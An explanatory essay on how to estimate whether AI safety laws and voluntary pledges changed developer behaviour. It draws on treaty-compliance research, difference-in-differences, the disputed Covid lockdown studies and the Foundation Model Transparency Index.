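# Estimating After the Fact Whether AI Safety Rules and Voluntary Commitments Made a Difference

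## What would it mean to say that an AI rule or pledge worked?

Policy evaluation is the study of what difference a law, an enforcement action or a voluntary commitment made. In AI safety, nearly all of its subjects date from 2023 or later, and they include both laws that bind companies and promises that companies made to governments. Its methods are much older and come from causal inference, the part of statistics that tries to separate the effects of a cause from what merely happened alongside it. Little of this work has been done on AI so far. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) remarked in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that hardly any evidence exists on the strengths and weaknesses of either voluntary or mandatory AI policy.

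Most of the cases come from a handful of measures. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on topics such as testing, security and public reporting, and nine more companies signed over the following year. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (*Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of AI rules from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, counts twenty). They promised to publish safety frameworks, which are documents that explain how a developer tests for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.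 California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from screening job applicants with automated tools unless an independent auditor has checked the tools for bias in the past year. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, after which OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks.

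### Compliance and effect

One of the White House commitments was to establish or join a forum for sharing safety standards. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* (Ee and O'Brien, 2023) records that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched such a body, the Frontier Model Forum, five days after the announcement. Four of the seven signatories had therefore kept that promise within a week, but not necessarily because they had made it. Companies can hardly set up an industry body in five days, so they probably began planning it before the announcement. They may have meant to found a forum anyway, and the White House wrote down what they had already told it. Or officials may have raised the idea in the talks beforehand, and the companies acted on it. The dates and the record of compliance are consistent with both explanations.

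Lawyers who study treaties have argued for decades over what it means for a rule to work. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, defined compliance as conformity between behavior and a rule, and effectiveness as the degree to which the rule induces a desired change in behavior. Compliance can be high even when a rule changes little. For most of their history, the international whaling treaties set total quotas at roughly the number of whales the industry wanted to catch, and compliance looked nearly perfect, though it later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its catch data. After the Soviet collapse, the successor states complied perfectly with many environmental treaties because their economies had shrunk and were polluting less. A rule can also change the behavior of people who break it. Drivers who do 60 in a 50 zone are all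 breaking the limit, but they may still be going slower than they would without it.

High compliance should arouse suspicion because it often means that states wrote a treaty asking for little more than they would have done without one, according to *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996). The same doubt applies to AI rules. CSIS found that the most demanding state proposals on frontier AI failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. A developer that already publishes a safety framework can satisfy much of SB 53 by continuing its current practice. Similarly, every White House signatory reports its models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Such laws may still make a difference. CSIS describes government rules and company frameworks as having evolved together, and some companies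 may have adopted their "existing practice" because they expected a law or had just signed a pledge.

### The outcome nobody observes

Statisticians make the word "because" precise with potential outcomes. For example, suppose a law's effect on a developer is measured by how many items on a list of 100 safety disclosures the developer makes. Y(1) is the number it makes with the law in force, and Y(0) is the number it would make over the same period without the law. The law's effect on that developer is Y(1) − Y(0). If the law covers the developer, there is a record of Y(1) but none of Y(0), which is called the counterfactual. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same unit, so nobody can observe the effect. Holland (1986) named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference in *Statistics and Causal Inference*.

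People routinely get around this problem in daily life. Holland uses the example of a light switch. Someone who flicks it and sees the light come on feels sure that the light would otherwise have stayed off, because it had been off until then. They would be much less sure if the light had been going on and off all evening for no apparent reason. AI companies are like that erratic light because their products and policies have kept changing since 2023, with and without new laws, so a company's conduct last year is a poor guide to its Y(0) this year.

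Since the effect on a single company is out of reach, researchers settle for an average. For a law or a pledge the usual target is the effect on the treated, the average difference the intervention made to those it applied to:

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | treated] = E[Y(1) | treated] − E[Y(0) | treated]

E stands for an average and the vertical bar means "among". The first term on the right is an average of outcomes that happened, so anyone with good records can compute it. The second term has to be estimated because it is an average of outcomes that did not happen. Every method of measuring the effect must estimate this term, and the methods differ in the assumptions that must hold for the estimate to be right.

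Y(0) also needs a description. "Without the law" might mean no rule at all, a weaker rule, or the same rule two years later, and each alternative gives a different effect. Holland thought people neglected the fact that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. California's SB 53, for example, followed SB 1047, an earlier bill from the same state senator, Scott Wiener. SB 1047 would have put duties on computing providers and auditors as well as developers, and would have required a means of shutting models down, but Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. SB 53 may have led developers to take more precautions than they would have with no law, but fewer than they would have under SB 1047. A supporter and a critic could therefore agree on every fact about SB 53 and still disagree about whether it helped, because they are comparing it with different alternatives. If the alternative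 is the same rule adopted later, the effect covers only the time between the two dates, plus any lasting advantage from starting early.

### Behavior, harm and cost

"Did it work?" runs together three questions: whether developers changed their behavior, whether the change reduced harm, and what it cost.

Behavior is the easiest to study, because companies leave documents, test reports and release dates whether or not a rule applies. Evidence about harm has to come from outside the companies, from counts of injuries, frauds, attacks or unfair rejections. Such counts are at least conceivable for Local Law 144, since employers turn down applicants every day. For the gravest risks there is almost nothing to count. SB 53 is aimed at catastrophes on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. If no such event occurs in the year before the law or the year after, the counts can't show whether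 the law averted a disaster or did nothing. Estimating cost requires records of compliance spending, delayed releases and products that companies kept off a market.

An answer to one of these questions seldom settles another. Disclosures can increase without reducing harm if they concern the wrong risks or nobody acts on them. A law that codifies existing practice may leave a developer's testing unchanged, while the developer still pays lawyers to document it. The one firm exception is that if a rule can reduce harm only by changing what developers do, and their behavior did not change, the rule did not reduce harm.

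### One set of figures, three estimates

An invented example shows how much the estimated effect of a law depends on the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without it. Before the law, the developers it regulates disclose an average of 40 out of 100 safety items; afterwards they disclose 60. Over the same period, developers outside the law go from 25 to 35. These unregulated developers are the comparison group, and their record is used to estimate the counterfactual.

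| Comparison | Arithmetic | Estimated effect | Implied disclosures without the law | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after, regulated developers only | 60 − 40 | 20 | 40 | Without the law, their disclosure would not have changed |
| Regulated against unregulated, after the law | 60 − 35 | 25 | 35 | Without the law, both groups would have disclosed the same amount |
| Difference-in-differences | (60 − 40) − (35 − 25) | 10 | 50 | Without the law, both groups would have changed by the same amount |

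All three calculations subtract an estimate of Y(0) from the 60 items that regulated developers disclose after the law. The before-and-after comparison uses 40, which assumes these developers would have added nothing without the law, although unregulated developers added 10 items. The comparison after the law uses 35, which assumes the two groups were otherwise alike, although they were 15 items apart before the law began. Difference-in-differences, the change in the treated group minus the change in the comparison group, adjusts for both problems. It adds the unregulated developers' gain of 10 to the regulated developers' starting point of 40, so Y(0) is 50 and the estimated effect is 10 items. By this estimate, the before-and-after figure of 20 includes 10 items that would have been added anyway, and the figure of 25 includes the 15-item gap that existed before the law.

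The disagreement can be worse with real data. In *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026) apply difference-in-differences to the US states that in 2014 expanded Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. In those states, the death rate among adults aged 20 to 64 rose by 3.7 per 100,000 between 2013 and 2014, which makes the expansion look harmful. The 2014 rate was also 56.2 per 100,000 lower than in states that had not expanded the program, which makes the expansion look highly beneficial, but the gap was already 53.7 in 2013. Difference-in-differences gives an estimated reduction of 2.6, with a standard error of 1.5, so chance could plausibly explain it. Baker and colleagues offer this number as a teaching example, not as the best available estimate.

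### What difference-in-differences takes on trust

The method assumes that both groups would have changed equally without the intervention, which economists call parallel trends. *Confounding and Regression Adjustment in Difference-in-Differences* (2019) calls this assumption untestable because no one can observe what the regulated developers would have done without the law. Researchers usually check whether the two groups moved together before the intervention. The check is worth making, but Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022) warn in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* that it often has too little statistical power to detect a real divergence.

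The usual threat is confounding, which occurs when something influences both who gets the intervention and the outcome. SB 53 covers developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million. Revenue on that scale also pays for safety staff and attracts reporters, and either might increase disclosure even without the law. Voluntary pledges are subject to selection, a form of confounding that arises because companies choose whether to sign. The signers may be the companies that were already inclined to do what the pledge describes.

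Roth and colleagues explain that difference-in-differences remains valid under selection as long as the resulting bias is the same before and after. Suppose the invented figures describe a pledge, with signers going from 40 to 60 items and the rest from 25 to 35. If the signers signed because they had always been the more open companies, their 15-item lead is present in both periods and the subtraction removes it. But if they signed because they had already decided to publish more the next year, and would have added 18 items without the pledge, the method still gives an estimate of 10. The true effect is 2, because the signers would have gained 8 more items than the rest anyway.

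Two more conditions are easy to overlook. The regulated companies must not have responded before the law began, or the "before" figure already includes part of the effect. The law also must not have changed what the comparison companies do, or their record no longer shows what would have happened without it.

Calculating an average effect requires choosing how to weight it. The Medicaid figures above weight each county by its adult population. When Baker and colleagues weighted every county equally, the fall of 2.6 deaths became a rise of 0.1. Neither figure is a mistake, because the first is an estimate for the average adult and the second is for the average county. AI developers are at least as unequal in size as counties, so the effect on the average company and the effect on the average user may differ considerably.

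The estimated effect can also depend on whether growth is measured in items or percentages. In the invented example, the unregulated developers rose by 10 items, or 40 percent. If the regulated developers would also have risen by 40 percent without the law, rather than by 10 items, they would have reached 56, and the estimated effect drops from 10 items to 4. Baker and colleagues point out that parallel trends can hold on one scale and fail on another. An evaluator can't choose between the scales from the four numbers alone and needs some account of how disclosure grows when no law applies.

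## Why did studies of the same lockdowns reach opposite answers?

In the spring of 2020, governments in Europe and the United States closed schools and businesses and told people to stay at home to slow the spread of Covid-19. Researchers who later estimated how many deaths this prevented had much better data than anyone studying AI policy has today, because dozens of governments had acted within weeks of one another and health agencies were counting deaths every day. Yet one team estimated that the measures prevented about 3.1 million deaths in 11 European countries, while another estimated 6,000 to 23,000 for the whole of Europe. The estimates differ mostly because the teams made different assumptions about what would have happened without the lockdowns.

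### A model in which only governments change behavior

The estimate of 3.1 million comes from *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues, 2020), which appeared in the journal *Nature*. Non-pharmaceutical interventions are measures other than drugs and vaccines, such as closing schools. Testing missed most infections in early 2020, so Flaxman and colleagues worked backward from deaths. Their model has two linked parts, which in simplified form are:

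new infections on day t = R(t) × recent infections, weighted by how infectious those people are on day t

expected deaths on day t = fatality rate × past infections, weighted by the share of deaths that come after each delay

The reproduction number, R(t), is the average number of people each infected person infects. An epidemic grows when it is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. The researchers took the fatality rate and the delays from earlier work, then looked for values of R(t) that would reproduce the deaths each country recorded.

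In the model, each country had its own starting value of R(t), which could change only on days when the government introduced one of five measures: encouraging social distancing, isolating people with symptoms, closing schools, banning public events, or ordering a lockdown. Each measure cut R(t) by the same proportion in every country, except for the last measure a country adopted, whose effect could differ by country.

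With these restrictions, R(t) fell from an average of 3.8 before the measures to 0.66 in early May, a drop of 82 percent. Flaxman and colleagues estimated that lockdown alone reduced it by 81 percent. To calculate deaths averted, they simulated the same epidemics with R(t) held at its starting value, which gave 3.1 million more deaths than the version with the measures, with a range of 2.8 to 3.5 million.

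The 11 countries had recorded about 129,000 deaths by then, so the simulation without measures implies around 3.2 million deaths in a population of 375 million, or more than 8 in every 1,000 people. It assumes that people would have kept working, traveling and meeting as they did at the start of March, even as millions died. Flaxman and colleagues called this counterfactual "illustrative only" and wrote that R(t) would have fallen even without government action, so the simulation overstates the deaths. They also noted that it leaves out patients who would have died because hospitals were full, which understates the deaths. They still considered the estimate plausible.

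Suppose the reproduction number R(t) in an imaginary country starts at 3.8. In the second week of March, people hear about the hospitals in Italy and stop going out, which halves R(t) to 1.9. Two weeks later the government orders a lockdown, which reduces R(t) by 60 percent, to 0.76. If a model lets R(t) change only when a measure begins, and the lockdown is the only measure included, the estimated effect of the lockdown will be the whole 80 percent fall from 3.8.

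The error in deaths averted is far larger because infections multiply. If each person infects 3.8 others, one case leads to about 790 new infections in the fifth round of transmission. If each infects 1.9, it leads to about 25. The model assumes that without the lockdown each person would have infected 3.8 others, although people had already brought that number down to 1.9 before the government acted.

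Voluntary caution is a confounder in these studies. News of rising deaths leads governments to issue orders and people to stay at home by choice, which lowers infections with or without an order. A method that doesn't account for this voluntary response separately will attribute its effect to the policy.

Kuhbandner and Homburg (2020) raised a different objection in a commentary on the paper. They pointed out that the reproduction number falls on its own as an epidemic spreads, because fewer people remain who can catch the disease. This effect can explain little of the fall in this case. Flaxman and colleagues estimated that only 3.2 to 4 percent of the population had caught the virus by May 4, and a large antibody survey in Spain closely matched their figure for that country. Removing 4 percent of the people who can be infected lowers the reproduction number by roughly 4 percent, but the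 observed drop was 82 percent.

### Why the last measure gets the credit

The claim that lockdown itself caused most of the fall in transmission has another weakness. All 11 countries introduced their measures between March 2 and March 29, often several within a few days. Deaths follow infections by about three weeks on average, but the delay varies a lot from person to person, so death counts show only roughly when transmission fell. Quite different combinations of effects can therefore produce nearly the same curve of deaths, which statisticians call an identifiability problem. Flaxman and colleagues accepted that they could not separate the effects of the other four measures, but they maintained that the effect of lockdown was identifiable.

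Sweden never locked down, but its deaths still fell. Its last measure was a ban on public events. Herby, Jonung and Hanke (2023), in a reply to critics of their work on lockdowns, pointed out that the model gives this ban a close-to-zero effect in Denmark and a huge one in Sweden. Other researchers reran the published code and found that the ban reduced R(t) by 71 percent in Sweden and by less than 2 percent in the other ten countries. The more likely explanation is that the model assigns most of the fall to whichever measure came last, which was lockdown in most of the other countries, though it is possible that Swedes responded to the ban very differently from everyone else.

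The rerun supports the second explanation. Sweden banned gatherings of more than 500 people on March 12 and of more than 50 on March 29, and a researcher could reasonably treat either date as the start of the ban. The choice determines which Swedish measure comes last. When the critics changed which measure was last, the large effect shifted to the new last measure.

Flaxman and colleagues had also let the effect of lockdown vary independently by country, and it remained large everywhere. This shows that the result didn't depend on pooling the countries, but it doesn't solve the timing problem, since lockdown still came last in most of them. Their estimate of the total fall in transmission during March, from all causes together, is better supported. For example, they put R(t) in France at 0.68, and a separate team using hospital records got 0.67. Some later modelers have not tried to separate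 the causes as finely. In a study of the Netherlands, Backer, Klinkenberg and colleagues (2025) estimated the combined effect of each set of measures.

### Businesses on both sides of a county line

*Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, by the economists Goolsbee and Syverson, uses data on customer visits to American businesses in the first months of the pandemic to examine how much people would have changed their behavior without orders. Shelter-in-place orders, which told residents to stay at home except for essential trips, often covered one county but not the next. Goolsbee and Syverson compared similar businesses in the same commuting zone, an area within which people travel to work, where one was under an order and the other was not. Customers of both businesses faced roughly the same outbreak and saw much the same news, so visits to the business without an order could be used to estimate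 what would have happened at the other if it had not been under one.

Visits fell by 60 percentage points overall, of which the legal restrictions explained only 7. Customers on both sides of the line had mostly stopped coming. Traffic began to drop before the orders took effect and closely followed the number of Covid deaths in the county. People also moved from large, busy stores to smaller, quieter ones in the same industry, as they would if they were afraid of infection. The orders did markedly shift spending from restaurants and bars toward groceries, and from "nonessential" businesses toward "essential" ones.

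Such a comparison could mislead because counties that never issued an order may differ from those that did. NBER's *Consumers' Fear of Virus Outweighs Lockdown's Impact on Business*, a summary of the research, reports similar results from comparing neighbors that both closed but at different times. The repeal of the orders provided a further check, because if orders had been keeping most customers away, lifting them should have brought a strong recovery. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, activity fell 8 percent when governments imposed orders and rose only 5 percent when they repealed them.

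The 7-point estimate could still be too low. An order in one county may frighten people in the next, and comparing the two counties subtracts any effect they share. This spillover makes the order look weaker than it was. Shoppers who crossed the county line to find an open store would push the estimate up instead.

Store visits measure behavior, and a small change in behavior can have a large effect on deaths. Suppose voluntary caution has brought the reproduction number down to 1.1, and an order then reduces it by another 12 percent, to 0.97. The order has added little to the overall change, but it has turned a growing epidemic into a shrinking one. After ten rounds of transmission, new infections per round would be 2.6 times their starting level without the order, and about a quarter below it with the order. Syverson cautioned that the findings do not mean sweeping lockdowns are ineffectual,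 because people take precautions for their own sake only up to a point. His work with Goolsbee is strong evidence that people would have changed their behavior without orders, but it does not estimate how many would have died.

Another study compared Sweden and South Korea, which had no mandatory stay-at-home orders or business closures, with eight countries that did. The statistician Andrew Gelman discussed it in a blog post, *What about that new paper estimating the effects of lockdowns etc?* (2021). Case growth slowed significantly in nine of the ten countries, including Sweden and South Korea. After subtracting the effect of the lighter measures, the researchers found no clear, significant benefit from the stricter ones in any country. They were comparing strict measures with mild ones, which is a different question from the one asked by Flaxman and colleagues, who compared everything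 governments did with doing nothing.

### Pooling the studies

A meta-analysis combines the results of earlier studies, which should help when those studies disagree. The economists Jonas Herby, Lars Jonung and Steve Hanke released one on lockdowns as a working paper in January 2022 and revised it that May as *A Literature Review and Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Lockdowns on COVID-19* (2022). The journal version is *Were COVID-19 lockdowns worth it?* (2024). In both of these versions, their search found 19,646 studies. They ruled out all but 1,220 by title, read 146 closely and judged 32 eligible. They could convert the results of 22 to a common measure, the percentage by which lockdowns reduced Covid-19 deaths in the first wave.

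| Estimated reduction in Covid-19 deaths | January 2022 | May 2022 and 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average lockdown, from studies using a stringency index | 0.2% | 3.2% |
| Shelter-in-place orders | 2.9% | 2.0% |
| Average lockdown, built up from nine specific measures | Not calculated | 10.7% |

The first row relies on an Oxford University index that scores each government's restrictions from 0 to 100. One study that Herby and colleagues included implied that each extra point prevented 0.2 deaths per million people. The average European lockdown scored 76, and Herby and colleagues estimated that a policy of official recommendations alone would score 44. Multiplying the 32-point difference by 0.2 deaths per million and by Europe's 748 million people gives about 4,800 deaths averted, or 2.8 percent of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred in the period. The calculation assumes that every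 point on the index has the same effect on deaths.

The 3.2 percent is the benefit of an average lockdown over government advice alone, in a population already taking precautions. Herby and colleagues acknowledged that some restrictions may have been needed to prompt those precautions. They cited a survey conducted around the day Boris Johnson announced the British lockdown, in which people who answered just after the announcement were more likely to say they had stopped going out at all. If mild orders have this effect, the figure may show only that strict lockdowns added little to mild ones.

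The 10.7 percent combines estimates for particular measures, adjusted for how much of the time each was in force. Business closures reduced deaths by 7.5 percent and school closures by 5.9 percent, while limits on gatherings apparently increased them by 5.9 percent. Mask mandates had the largest effect, at 18.7 percent, but that estimate came from three studies, and few people were under such a mandate that spring. The individual estimates are fragile because some studies looked at only one or two measures and may have credited them with the effect of others that began at the same time. When Herby and colleagues replaced outlying results and weights with the nearest less extreme ones, the total ranged from 0.5 to 15.8 percent.

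### What counts as a lockdown, and which studies count

Herby and colleagues define a lockdown as any policy with at least one compulsory restriction, even if it is only a rule requiring masks. Neil Ferguson of Imperial College London, one of the researchers on the *Nature* paper, objected in comments published by the Science Media Centre that this definition would put the United Kingdom in permanent lockdown from the first March restrictions onward. In their 2023 reply to a separate critique by Banholzer, Lison and Vach, Herby and colleagues conceded that the definition means little for a country that only cancels public events. They argued that this doesn't affect their results, because the estimates concern the average package of restrictions in Europe and the United States, which was much stricter. That is a fair defense of the arithmetic, but a reader who takes "lockdown" to mean an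 order to stay at home could easily apply the 3.2 percent estimate to the wrong policy.

The rules for including studies mattered more. Herby and colleagues accepted only studies that measured deaths and used difference-in-differences. They excluded every study whose counterfactual came from a transmission model, including the one by Flaxman and colleagues, on the grounds that such models can show only the combined effect of orders and voluntary caution. They also excluded synthetic control studies, which compare one country with a weighted mix of others, partly because the period of Covid before the lockdowns was too short to match the countries on. They later wrote that this exclusion may have been unnecessary, and that including one or two such studies would have strengthened their conclusion.

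Excluding the transmission models removes one questionable assumption, but difference-in-differences relies on another, parallel trends, which are rare in epidemics. Suppose deaths are doubling every week in two countries, from 100 to 200 in one and from 10 to 20 in the other. If the first country locks down and the lockdown does nothing, its deaths still rise by 90 more than the second country's, so the lockdown looks deadly in a comparison of raw numbers. A comparison of growth rates correctly shows no effect. The same problem arose in the invented example of AI disclosures, with the choice between items and percentages, but it is much worse in an epidemic.

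Herby and colleagues excluded studies that looked only at the timing of lockdowns, a rule that was not in the plan they published before doing the analysis. They disclosed in a footnote that they settled on it in mid-September 2021, more than two months after their first search. They argued that studies of well-timed lockdowns would exaggerate the effect of the average lockdown. But researchers publish a plan to fix such choices before anyone knows which results they will remove.

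### One study with nine-tenths of the weight

A more basic problem with the 0.2 percent in the January 2022 version was that it depended mostly on one study. Herby and colleagues weighted each study by its precision (1 divided by its standard error), so studies with less statistical noise counted for more. A study by Chisadza, Clance and Gupta, which found that stricter policies were associated with slightly more deaths, had a weight of 7,390 out of a total of about 8,050.

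Chernozhukov, Kasahara and Schrimpf (2022), in *Comments on the "John Hopkins" Meta Study*, argued that one study in the meta-analysis had estimated the wrong quantity. The study related deaths on a given day to the strictness of policy on the same day. People die weeks after they catch the virus, so today's policy cannot affect today's deaths, but today's deaths can affect today's policy because governments tighten restrictions when many people are dying. A positive relationship therefore shows governments responding to deaths, but the meta-analysis treated it as evidence that lockdowns cause deaths. Weighting studies by precision did not solve this problem, because it gives more weight to a precise estimate even when the study has estimated the wrong thing.

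Chernozhukov and colleagues reran the analysis on similar data with about 30,000 observations. They reproduced the positive relationship when they used same-day policy. When they used policy from 21 days earlier and looked at the growth of deaths, stricter policy predicted slower growth. They claimed only that this is consistent with lockdowns reducing deaths. Their model explained about a tenth of one percent of the variation in death growth, so it is better evidence about the mistake than about the size of the effect.

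The May 2022 revision raised the average reduction in deaths from 0.2 to 3.2 percent. In the 2024 version, the disputed study has 9 percent of the total weight (69 out of about 745), and its estimate has changed from a 0.1 percent increase in deaths to an 11.7 percent increase. Removing it would raise the average reduction from 3.2 to about 4.8 percent. The objection was therefore decisive against the first headline figure but matters much less for the later one.

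The 2023 reply does not address the point about same-day policy. The journal version discusses reverse causality, the possibility that deaths were driving policy, in general terms. It argues that governments mostly copied their neighbors, and that no European country with more than 100,000 people had recorded over one Covid death per million on the day its restrictions passed 60 on the index. That is a reasonable answer for the decision to lock down in March, but it works less well for the disputed study, whose data ran to September 2020. By then, governments had been adjusting their rules to the death toll for months. Herby and colleagues chose the 21-day estimate from another study, which reported results at several time lags, precisely because of reverse causality, and by that standard they should have excluded the same-day study.

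### A hundred thousand ways to analyze the same data

Every study so far involved choices that another competent researcher might have made differently. Eran Bendavid of Stanford and Chirag Patel of Harvard tried to run all the reasonable combinations of these choices, an approach called multiverse analysis, and describe the results for a general audience in *100,000 models show that not much was learned*. Their data covered 16 types of government response in 181 countries during 2020 and 2021. They used four outcomes: reported cases, estimated infections, Covid-19 deaths, and excess deaths from all causes. Using excess deaths avoids disputes over who died of Covid. Combining these with different ways of setting up the analysis produced 99,736 models.

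In 42 percent of the models, outcomes improved after governments adopted stricter responses. Bendavid and Patel also looked at subsets, such as the models that used cases as the outcome, and neither helpful nor unhelpful results clearly dominated in any of them. They concluded that the data do not support the confident claims that scientists and public health institutions had made about closing schools and banning gatherings.

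This is good evidence that a researcher could have reached either answer through defensible choices, and that a single published model deserves less trust than its standard error suggests. It is weaker evidence that the policies did nothing. The 42 percent is a share of models, not the probability that restrictions helped. The models use the same data, so they share many of the same flaws. If governments tightened their rules whenever an outbreak was getting worse, restrictions would tend to look harmful in thousands of models, and adding more models would not correct the bias. Correcting it requires a comparison in which differences in restrictions don't depend on the outbreak, as Goolsbee and Syverson tried to make with neighboring counties.

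### Which disagreements mattered most

Most of the gap between the two headline figures comes from the choice of counterfactual. Flaxman and colleagues estimated 3.1 million averted deaths, about 96 percent of the deaths in their no-intervention scenario, while the stringency studies give a reduction of 3.2 percent. Weighting the stringency studies differently could not close that gap, since the different averages in the 2024 meta-analysis range only from 2.8 to 8.9 percent. Even the largest estimate from a single study in that group is a 35 percent reduction, or about 103,000 deaths averted in Europe.

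Part of this gap exists because researchers were answering different questions. A government deciding in March 2020 whether to act at all needed a comparison with inaction, while one choosing between orders and advice needed a comparison with advice. Either comparison is valid if the researcher states it. What people would have done voluntarily, however, is a matter of fact rather than a choice of comparison, so any counterfactual without government action has to include it. Leaving it out made the estimate of 3.1 million too high by an unknown amount.

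Definition, weighting and specification caused smaller disagreements, but these mattered a great deal for judging whether the effect was closer to zero or to 10 percent. A broad definition of lockdown combined mask rules with stay-at-home orders. The weights in the first version of the meta-analysis gave one misdirected study more influence than all the others combined. Specification, meaning the choice of outcome, time lag and scale, could change the sign of the result.

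The voluntary response and the choice of alternative are the problems most likely to recur in AI policy. After a widely reported AI failure, developers may tighten their testing within weeks to protect their customers and reputations, and legislators may respond to the same failure by passing a law months later. An evaluator who assumes that developers change only when a law takes effect will credit the law with the earlier voluntary changes as well as its own effect. If a pledge, a new company policy and a statute arrive close together, the evaluator may credit the last one with the effects of all three. Weighting matters less for now because there are hardly any estimates of the effects of AI rules to pool.

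## Can developers' behavior be measured well enough to see a change?

Evaluators of AI rules need the regulated companies' conduct measured in the same way before and after a rule. The researchers who disagreed about lockdowns could all consult daily counts of deaths, but evaluators have no such record of what AI developers do. Most of what outsiders know comes from the developers, who decide what to publish and can stop publishing it. If the measure changes between two dates, or covers only the companies that cooperate, a change in the figures may not reflect a change in conduct.

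### An index that rose and then fell

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, is one of the few measures that track AI companies over several years. It scores developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products are built on, against 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reveals how much computing power it used in training. The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 40.69 in December 2025. The researchers changed their method for both the 2024 and 2025 editions, so these averages are not enough to conclude that companies opened up under public pressure and then closed again.

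*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) kept the same 100 indicators as the 2023 index but changed how the information was collected. In 2023 the researchers searched the internet for what each company had published, while in 2024 they asked the companies to submit reports. Information the companies released during the 2024 scoring process added 14.2 points to the average score, about two-thirds of the rise. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, went from 25 to 75 although the researchers assessed the same model in both years. Its new disclosures were real, and included the carbon emissions from training the model. But companies made such disclosures because researchers had sent them a questionnaire, and an evaluator using these scores to judge a law or pledge from the same months could easily attribute the disclosures to that law or pledge. Bommasani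 and colleagues call it "notoriously difficult" to attribute changes in corporate behavior.

Some of the remaining rise may come from information that was already public in 2023 but that the researchers missed. In 2025 they had an AI agent repeat their searches on six companies. It found more information than they had on an average of 13 indicators per company, though it also missed things they had found.

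The changes in 2025 were larger. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) kept only nine indicators unchanged, added 55 new ones and derived the other 36 from old ones. Some indicators became stricter. A company could once earn a point by describing its model's capabilities as vaguely as "text generation", but now it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for. The set of companies changed too, and the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 percent (14 of 19) to 30 percent (7 of 23), according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The researchers wrote the reports for six other companies themselves.

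### Nine companies, two tests

Nine companies have scores for both 2024 and 2025, which makes it possible to remove some of these changes.

| Companies compared | Average in 2024 | Average in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies scored that year (14, then 13) | 57.9 | 40.7 | −17.2 |
| The nine scored in both years | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| The seven of these that wrote their own reports both times | 56.0 | 54.1 | −1.9 |
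| The same seven without IBM | 54.7 | 47.3 | −7.3 |

Changes in which companies were scored account for 11 points of the 17-point fall in the average score. The five developers scored in 2024 but not in 2025 had averaged about 63, while the four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5.

The other six points are harder to interpret. Two of the nine companies, Anthropic and Mistral, did not write their own reports in 2025, and reports written by the researchers scored about half as much on average as those written by companies. A company can disclose facts that no outsider could find, so the missing reports probably lowered the scores. But companies that decline to report may also be more secretive. Wan and colleagues checked whether they are by using six indicators that a company can satisfy only by releasing something publicly, such as a model's weights (the numbers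 that make it work). Companies that reported earned 4.6 of these six points on average, and the rest earned 3.5. Every company earned two of the six, so the averages on the other four were 2.6 and 1.5, a gap wide enough to suggest a real difference in openness.

Leaving out Anthropic and Mistral reduces the fall to 1.9 points, but that figure depends on IBM, whose score rose from 64 to 95. Scores fell at five of the other six companies.

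Some companies clearly stopped disclosing information, however the reports are scored. AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data in 2024 but later stopped, and OpenAI stopped naming Microsoft Azure as its computing provider. Meta, whose score fell from 60 to 31, published no technical report for its Llama 4 models. The scores therefore support the claim that particular companies became less open about their newest models. They don't show that the industry's transparency fell by 17 points, or how much of the nine companies' six-point decline is due to a harder test. Scoring the same reports against both the old and new indicators would have separated the effect of the harder test from any real decline in openness.

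A comparison group corrects for a change in how scores are measured only if the change affects both groups equally. Seven of the nine companies signed the European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, in full, and their average score fell by 2.4 points between 2024 and 2025. The average for the two that did not, AI21 Labs and Meta, fell by 19. The difference-in-differences estimate is therefore that signing raised scores by almost 17 points. But the Code came out midway through the 2025 scoring, and Wan and colleagues believe it had not yet influenced how much companies disclosed. This makes the calculation close to a placebo test, an analysis run where no effect can exist, yet the estimated effect is large. Most of it comes from the large drop in Meta's score, because the comparison group has only two companies.

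### What a missing audit means

New York City's Local Law 144 should be easier to study, because employers that use a covered hiring tool must post a summary of its bias audit online and notify candidates that they use it. For *Null Compliance* (2024), researchers at Cornell University and the Data & Society Research Institute sent 155 students to look for these documents in the autumn of 2023, a few months after the law took effect. The students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Only 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 a notice.

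Nobody knows how many employers the law covered, so the 95 percent that posted no audit did not necessarily break it. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different obligations, and each decides for itself whether the law applies to it. The share of covered employers that met the posting requirement would be 100 percent if the law covered only the 18 that posted audits, but 10 percent if it covered 180.

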